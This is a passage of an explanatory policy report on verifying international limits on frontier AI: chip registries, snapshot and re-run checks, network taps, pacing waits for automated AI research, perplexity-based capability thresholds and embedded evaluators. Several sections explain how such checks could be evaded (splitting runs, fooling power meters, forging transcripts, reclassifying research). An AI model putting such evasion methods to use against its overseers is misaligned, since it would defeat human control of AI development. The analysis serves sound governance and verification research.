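Critics also disagree with MIRI about the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify their treaty, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear power station. But they must rely on expert opinion, because superintelligence has no failure records like those engineers have for reactors. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, while most gave a lower figure. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, has called general intelligence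 based on language models "complete BS", according to The Decoder. If he is right, the treaty would delay useful products to prevent something that present methods could not produce.

IFP warns that slowing the frontier could slow economic growth and delay cures for diseases. The MIRI draft exempts uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and people could keep using today's models. The loss would come from forgoing what only a more capable general model could do, which is very hard to estimate. A government that feared extinction would accept a large loss, but one that mainly feared AI-assisted hacking might get more for its money by securing its computers.

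The treaty would also concentrate power. Governments would track researchers, decide which ideas they could publish and hold a list of almost every large group of AI chips. Two countries would control the council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might otherwise control superintelligence. Their comparison assumes that someone builds superintelligence and keeps it under control. Readers who expect AI to remain a powerful but ordinary technology would see a much less alarming alternative to the new police powers.

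Rules of this kind can also outlast their purpose. The draft has no expiry date. The suggested condition for lifting the limits is that researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI control and there is an established consensus that their methods work. Some experts would probably still disagree, and either the United States or China could veto any change. A country that had fallen behind would have a selfish reason to use its veto. An expiry date would prevent a veto from keeping the limits in place, but both countries might spend the last year of the treaty preparing to race. The council could limit chip production to make that harder.

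By late 2026 the draft was also beginning to look dated. It mostly restricts training because the models that existed in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. IFP describes a later project in which Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and one project is not much evidence. But if existing models can do AI research, inspectors would also need to know what people were asking the models to do. Scher and colleagues think that would be much harder to check than training, and perhaps impossible.

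They accept that no government is ready to sign, so they describe a route that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and some tracking of chips. The two countries would later warn each other of large training runs and test ways of monitoring chips, before negotiating any limits. IFP recommends some of the same early steps, although it does not want a general halt. Supporters of quite different policies could therefore work together for several years, though opponents of a treaty would have to accept that this work would make one easier to enforce.

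### One project for everyone

Other proposals call for governments to build advanced AI together. Many are modeled on CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that would be too expensive for most of them to build alone.

Ho and colleagues proposed a modest AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to study risks. Companies could defeat the project by refusing access to their best models. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where some of them could do more good. The more ambitious Frontier AI Collaborative, also proposed by Ho and colleagues, would develop or acquire advanced AI and share it with poorer countries. The promise of access might persuade some governments to accept international rules, but the shared systems could have military or criminal uses.

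Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work. Without rivals, its researchers could take as long as they needed. But members would still need nearly everything in the MIRI draft to enforce the ban, and would then have to agree on who controlled the results.

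CERN is a poor precedent for that last problem because it publishes its findings and its particle collisions have no military use. The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, is a closer one. Its designers planned to spread nuclear plants among many countries as a safeguard. That safeguard would be weaker for AI, because a government that copied the finished model from one site could run it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would consider a joint project only once the world was ready to lift the ban. They doubt that an international body would know how to control superintelligence any better than the companies do.

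| Proposal | Who would have to join | What they would give up | Enforcement | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The United States and China | Some secrecy about accidents | None | Late or unanswered warnings |
| Scientific commission | As many governments as possible | Almost nothing | None | Political pressure, slow reports |
| Hassabis's standards body | American companies first | A month before each release | Access to the US market | Downloadable foreign models, models used only inside companies |
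| Certification of whole countries | Most large economies | Some freedom to set their own rules | Bans on imports and on chip sales | Goods that show no trace of AI, a trade war between large economies |
| Slowing down at a threshold | The United States, China and their leading companies | Little until someone crosses the threshold | Incentives for companies, still undefined | A late or disputed threshold |
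| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Larger training runs, much AI research, secrecy in data centres | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Hidden research, vetoed inspections, nuclear-armed countries that stay out |
| Exclusive joint project | Nearly every country able to build advanced AI | All separate work on it | A ban on everyone else's projects | Theft of the model, disputes over who controls it |

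## Checking limits on computing power

A cap on training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would only work if governments couldn't break it unnoticed. Most plans for checking such a cap start with advanced chips, because only a few factories make them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to learn much from its consumption alone. According to Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

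### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a developer might get 40 percent of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching the cap in that time would take about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server's power, so the run would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes.

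A government could try to hide the run by splitting it across ten sites, each with 3,200 chips and drawing 4.5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. If it also slowed the run to take a year, it would need only 7,900 chips in total, or 790 per site, and each site would draw about 1.1 megawatts. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, were unsure whether anyone could find sites of roughly that size.

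Scattered chips have to exchange updates over long distances, which usually makes them somewhat less efficient. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this loss will become small, because they want methods of checking that would still work if it did.

But splitting a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and slowing it down gives inspectors a year to find the chips instead of three months. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centres.

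### How better algorithms weaken a cap

Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, gives a similar estimate of a halving about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold drop each year. The true rate could be quite different. A 2024 Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023 put the halving time at five to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold drop each year.

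The uncertainty matters a lot after a few years. The table shows how many H100s someone would need to run for 90 days to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when the agreement began.

| Years after the start | 1.8-fold yearly gain | 3-fold yearly gain | 5.3-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 18,000 | 11,000 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 5,500 | 1,200 | 220 |

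At the slow end, a violator would still need a fairly large data centre after three years, but at the fast end, 28 servers in one room would be enough. Newer chips would lower these numbers further.

Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and the limit would affect more harmless work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that any agreement could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely. They think verification should give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If the defences took longer than expected, states could also restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments on algorithms, though at a high cost.

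### Accounting for chips and their time

An inspector has to find out whether a country has undeclared chips and whether its declared chips are doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues add checks on whether the owner has described the declared work truthfully and whether that work follows the rules. A government that wants to cheat only has to beat the weakest of these four checks.

Compute accounting supports these checks by tracking how chips are used. If a country declares a million H100s, those chips can perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent use, or 31 times the cap. A run just over the cap would therefore take only about 3 percent of the chips' time, and to rule one out, their owners would have to account convincingly for the other 97 percent. In a single data centre with 100,000 chips, the same run would take about a third of the chips' time over the same period and be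 much harder to hide.

The accounts must start from a reliable count of chips. Under Shavit's plan, governments would watch the production lines, record a unique number for each chip and follow it through packaging and every later sale. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would have to account for them. Inspectors would check the registry by asking to see randomly chosen chips. They would learn how many chips each company had and where it kept them. An enemy could use that information to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

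Chips could also help prove where they are. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The method needs no on-site visit, but it reveals only a rough location, and a government that extracted the chip's secret signing key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone relies on the method.

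Governments could start a registry today, but they would have trouble finding the chips already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Many were weaker than an H100, but if all four million had been H100s, a registry that missed 1 percent would miss 40,000, more than the forbidden run needs. Smuggling makes the gap larger, and Egan writes that it has already given China illegal access to advanced chips. Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones outclass them, which is true for someone trying to reach the frontier. But better algorithms would make the missing chips more useful each year to someone trying to reach a fixed level of ability.

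### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can photograph construction sites and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect waste heat. Governments already have both and can use them without the other country's permission. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to combine them with intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. A single new site drawing 45 megawatts would be hard to conceal for long, but a one-megawatt site could sit inside a factory that already uses far more power. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, partly because finding a data centre reveals little about what its chips are doing.

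Inspectors could learn more from meters inside a data centre. If the chips were doing hidden work, they might draw more power than the declared work required, the declared work might seem oddly slow, or the detailed pattern of power use might look wrong. The meters would reveal little about a company's models. But to interpret the readings, inspectors would need to know how efficiently the declared work could have run. A company that could do a job at 50 percent of the chips' top speed might claim to have managed only 40 percent, and use the difference for hidden work.

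Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to identify what chips are doing from power use alone when a government is trying to fool the meters. They think it would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples for comparison. For a country with a million chips, a 5 percent error in accounting for chip time would leave enough unexplained for a forbidden run. Meters could give inspectors useful warnings fairly soon, but proving compliance would require much better estimates than anyone can make now.

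### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors could visit data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. They would see the layout and equipment, but could not tell what the chips were computing without access to the code or records of the work. A company that did not want foreigners in its buildings could instead send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site, after removing any storage that held secrets.

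Inspectors could also limit what a data centre can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up only a few bytes per word. But it could not easily join a large training run, because the groups would have to exchange updates repeatedly, and each update to a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

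The equipment to limit communication between groups of chips mostly exists, and inspectors would not need to see any code. They would need continuing access to the cables, however, and developers are learning to train models with less communication. The limit would also do little to stop work that fits inside one group or sends out only text. Developers now train models partly on text written by other copies of the model, so a group that seemed to be serving customers could be producing training material for another site.

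### Snapshots and re-run training

Shavit's scheme would give inspectors evidence of past work, so they would not need to watch the chips all the time. A model in training is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that change at every step, and each chip holds a share of them. At random moments, software built into the chip would pause the work, copy the chip's share of the weights and calculate a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The owner would keep the copy. The chip would either store the hash where the owner could not alter it or send it, signed, to a server that the inspectors trusted. The timing must be random because an owner who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights.

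The owner would also keep a transcript of each run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When inspectors read a hash from a chip, the owner would have to produce a transcript that accounts for it. The inspectors would then pick a few segments of the run at random, start from the saved weights at the beginning of each, and repeat the training up to the next saved copy. The results should match closely but not exactly, because tiny hardware errors add up.

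All of this would happen on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides had checked and that had no outside connection. The inspectors would find out whether the run broke the rules, without seeing the data or the weights.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. Suppose the country with a million chips continues a run until it reaches twice the cap. Snapshots from the first half would not show a violation, because the run was still legal then. During the second half, 32,000 chips work on it for 90 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding one from the past month. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip would therefore have a 0.032 × 0.95, or about 3 percent, chance of exposing the run. After 75 inspections, at 25 a month, the chance that all of them have missed it is 0.97^75, or about 10 percent.

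Slowing the run would hardly reduce the chance of detection. If 7,900 chips did the same work over a year, each inspection would have only a 0.75 percent chance of success, but inspectors would make 300 inspections at 25 a month and would again catch the run about nine times in ten. They might catch it much later, though, which could let the country build a dangerous lead. Splitting the run across sites would make no difference as long as the registry listed all the chips.

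A lower cap would require many more inspections. For a world with ten million H100s, Shavit calculated that about 6,000 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run slightly above 10^26 FLOP. Catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 2.4 million. An inspector might check 1,000 chips a year, so the number of inspectors would rise from six to 2,400. For runs of 10^25 FLOP, and with ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors would be needed, slightly fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. These figures assume that violators use their chips at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, they would need more chips, so fewer inspections would be enough. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the number of inspections needed to catch a model of the same ability also triples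 every year.

The calculation works only if owners can't forge transcripts, and researchers have already found ways to fool early versions of the re-run test. An owner might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known procedure. Owners could also be required to record a hash of their training data in advance, so that they could not invent data afterwards to fit a snapshot. That requirement would be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task and much of the data does not exist when the run begins.

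Companies also use the same chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and inspectors have no reliable way to tell which chips should be saving snapshots. Shavit would exempt some chips until inspectors have one, so the scheme could clear only the chips that a country had agreed to include. He described the scheme as a design with open problems. The sampling is probably its most reliable part, and inspectors could also use it to check serial numbers and look for broken seals.

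### Recording network traffic

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A device called a network tap copies a random sample of this traffic. Inspectors could compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should have produced, and so detect both false descriptions of that work and undeclared work.

The traffic may contain a company's weights or its customers' data, so the inspectors should not see it directly. Harack and colleagues would have the devices record only "commitments", which work like the hashes in Shavit's scheme. The owner would later bring the actual data to a neutral data centre built and guarded by both sides. There a program would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test whether the work had followed the rules and report only the result. The tests could stay secret too, because an owner who knew them could prepare a model to pass.

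Each government would worry that the other's taps were built for spying or sabotage. They could reduce this risk by designing the taps together, publishing the design and taking apart a random sample. Such checks are more realistic for taps than for AI chips, because taps can use older and much simpler parts. Harack and colleagues think that governments could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. This processor would be more ambitious than a simple tap, because it could also inspect a chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with.

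### Security features inside the chip

In principle, a chip can report its own work more precisely than any outside device could. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved basic software. That software could issue a signed certificate for every job, showing which code and data produced a given model. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's data. Leading AI chips already have versions of both features.

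*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks that companies and regulators could use this approach at scale now for commercial models, but he is not confident that current versions would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to defeat them. The demonstration could not settle that question because the organisations involved wanted it to succeed.

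Such security features have a poor record against attackers much weaker than a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. A government that owns the chips can also open them and spend months probing them. Shavit accepts that it could defeat their protections, but expects most physical attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice. If a government tampered with every chip in a secret training run, random inspections would have a good chance of finding at least one.

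A flaw the manufacturer put in on purpose would be harder to find. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect American-designed chips, and American officials would distrust Huawei's. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Engineers could take apart a random sample, but they would need the design to compare it with, and chip designers guard their designs closely.

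Engineers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues expect any new feature to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, even if governments agreed on a design.

Some proposals go further and would have chips refuse to run forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence. Licensing would also disable hidden chips, which certificates alone cannot do. But whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or using a weaker version in which the inspecting side could see each licence but not refuse it.

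### Reports from staff

Running thousands of chips takes many people, any of whom could tell an inspector about a violation. A protected channel would let staff report privately on a narrow set of questions, so they would not have to reveal trade secrets. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies. These methods need no new technology and could expose a hidden site as easily as a false declaration.

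The chance that someone reports a secret run depends on how many people know about it and who they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it is 18 percent. Real employees do not decide independently, and a government would pick loyal ones and threaten the rest. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

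Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues think they are too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, though useful as a second line of evidence. The more cautious view seems right for a closed political system. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, reports from staff might catch most large violations, so the more open country would be watched more closely than its rival.

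### How soon the methods could be ready

Researchers had identified most of these options by 2024. That year, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, listed the work still to do, including developing tamper-proof devices that protect privacy and having experts try to defeat the checks. In 2026, IFP recommended much the same work. It judged that no verification technology was mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side.

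In the most definite forecast, Harack and colleagues found that governments could not reliably check rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. In their summary, they rate the same rules as verifiable after five years of such work. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical obstacle they identified, and think a full set of methods could give six largely independent assurances. They give no date for this in their main findings, and warn that a state could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

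The agreement among these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks. Miles Brundage worked on both Baker's paper and Harack's, and Scher also contributed to Harack's. Baker's is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. All three mostly analyse designs, and an attacker with money and time may find flaws that this analysis misses.

Tests of working equipment began only recently. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two efforts in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that records network traffic and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The testbed is more informative than the pilot because that team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well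 as its successes. The paper, which comes from a company with a stake in the field, gives no results for either. Good results from a few racks would not show whether the methods work across a hundred thousand chips whose owner wants to cheat.

Building prototypes of these checks would cost little compared with a single large data centre. IFP estimates that an advanced rack costs more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototyping costs tens of millions. It recommends contests in which teams sign mock agreements about their own small clusters and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. It also wants a complete pilot data centre whose checks American intelligence agencies would try to defeat. The timeline of years in Harack's forecast begins only when someone starts this kind of work in earnest.

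Governments that wanted a limit sooner would have to give inspectors more access to make up for the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about this, since people can count chips and watch doors without any new devices. But that much access would bring back the problem Coe and Vaynman described, because inspectors might learn far more than whether a country had kept its word. IFP expects that an agreement today would need either large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Inspectors could check a closure fairly easily by confirming that the power was off, but a closure would also stop harmless uses of the chips.

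## Checking the pace of automated AI research

In their July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies wanted the US government to help pace automated AI research. A cap on large training runs would not directly limit this research, because much of it consists of small experiments. If a company split 10^26 FLOP evenly among a thousand experiments, each would use only a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP cap, or about ten days on 290 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed.

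The AI agents that plan experiments and write code for AI research run on the same chips that serve customers. Power readings look much the same whether an agent is repairing Anthropic's training software or a bank's website. An inspector could tell the two apart by reading the prompts and the code, but those are among the company's most valuable secrets.

Counting chips could also miss an acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent speedup. A chip registry might therefore have shown nothing unusual.

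### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which put that share at under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The index counts work rather than progress, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still contribute far less than a quarter of the important ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. In a simple METR forecast cited by IFP, AI does more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032.

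OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI now works. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed the steep improvement of the company's models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He added, however, that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

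The share due to AI seems larger at Anthropic. The company found in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its progress. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused four fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, just short of a doubling, so the two findings are closer than they look. Ajeya Cotra of METR still thought, from reading the report, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

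METR's estimate relies heavily on a benchmark index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Independent testing by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, IFP reports. METR most likely reached a different result because it could see models that Anthropic had not released. It learned of three such models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Including new models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. A government that tested only public models might therefore notice a speedup months after it began.

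Staff opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a whole company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. In an earlier METR experiment, described in its survey report (METR, 2026), people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

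Counts of code are more objective but almost as hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there, if each line is as good and concise as before. That is a large assumption about code written by AI, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

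### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic has tried to slow the loop in which AI models help build their successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable, though it exempts safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build another.

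The 14-day rule is a company experiment, as Business Standard points out, and Anthropic itself decides which models it covers. Amodei wants a law with a longer wait. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes the speed limit as one of five principles for US legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would again be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

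The effect of the wait depends on what the company does in the meantime. Suppose it needs 120 days to get from one model to the next when the newest model helps from the start. If it stops work on the successor during the wait, the cycle lengthens by the whole wait. If it instead continues at half the usual speed with the previous model's help, each day of waiting adds only half a day.

| Wait | Cycle if work stops | Models a year | Cycle if work continues at half speed | Models a year |
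|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 | 120 days | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 2.7 | 127 days | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 2.0 | 150 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 1.7 | 165 days | 2.2 |

The Anthropic polls would imply that research runs at half speed during the wait, since staff had claimed about half as large a gain from the older model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months earlier. If staff exaggerated the difference between the two models, the wait would slow research less. If research with the older model ran at 90 percent of normal speed, even a 90-day wait would add only nine days.

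A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. If automation cut the cycle to 30 days, a 60-day wait would triple it to 90. If each model needed its predecessor's help, the wait would also allow at most six generations a year, however fast the AI worked. This is the best argument for the control rod. But the wait would not limit how much each generation improves on the last.

Companies also overlap their projects. Anthropic's three unreleased models were finished much less than four months apart. If a company finished a new model every 45 days and had to wait 60 days before using each one, the newest model researchers could use would always be 60 to 105 days old. They would be working one or two models behind, which would slow them down but not stop them.

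Checking compliance would require knowing when training ended, whether the model was advanced enough for the rule to apply, and what people used it for. All three are open to dispute. A company could use an unfinished copy while training continued, or improve its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable". It could also classify useful capability research as safety research, sometimes in good faith, because the two overlap. Records of who used which model would settle many of these disputes, but the company itself keeps those records.

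The agency's officials could misuse a power to extend the wait, for instance to favour one company. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold that power. But leaving the decision to the companies means trusting people with a more direct interest in ending the wait early.

Amodei would also let the agency block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on compute, and capability thresholds would at least reflect gains from better algorithms. He has not proposed specific thresholds.

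### A limit on how capable a model may be

OpenAI made a similar proposal on November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI reasons that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because that has become harder as models improve.

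OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means the model predicted the text better.

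Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began producing what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or around 50 percent, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

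A shared score has a real advantage over a cap on FLOP, because a model trained with a better algorithm gets a better score even if it used no more compute. It would also work however much of the research AI had done. But Pachocki himself lists four problems:

- Companies train on different data and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. A regulator could not work out from 0.70 whether a model can help build a weapon.
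- It leaves out advances after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Close to that floor, a small improvement could go with a large leap in ability.

The third problem is probably the most serious for a binding limit. As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own chart, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. A company near the limit could stop pretraining and put its effort into later stages. It could also leave material that resembles the test out of pretraining and teach it afterwards, which would make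 the base model look weaker than the finished product.

The first problem looks easier to solve, at least between companies that cooperate. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, splitting text into tokens the same way, and reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For companies that split text differently, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested dividing the surprise by the number of bytes instead of tokens. They would still need test data that none of them had trained on, and a trusted party to hold it.

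Perplexity has no human reference point, so even a perfect score would not show how far a model had surpassed people. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it. Perplexity could serve as a warning sign for now, but it needs much more work before anyone could write it into an agreement.

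### Evaluators inside the company

Waiting periods and capability limits both depend on facts that only the company can see. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Fudenberg and Koh also suggested them as a way to catch a secret speedup sooner.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and details of model architecture. METR can publish without permission, but Anthropic may insist on redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the redactions were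 justified.

With that access, an evaluator could probably check a 14-day wait fairly well. She could compare the date when training ended with the records of who used the model, read a sample of the exempt safety projects and ask the researchers what they did during the wait. Power meters and network taps could not do as much. But thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that Anthropic and OpenAI give less than the "employee-like" access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide.

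Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The volume of documents will also grow as AI does more of the research. A bigger difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Amodei's proposed law would require evaluators at every frontier company.

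METR's review of Anthropic's research speed gives some idea of what such access can achieve, although it began earlier and Anthropic treats it as separate from the embedded team. METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

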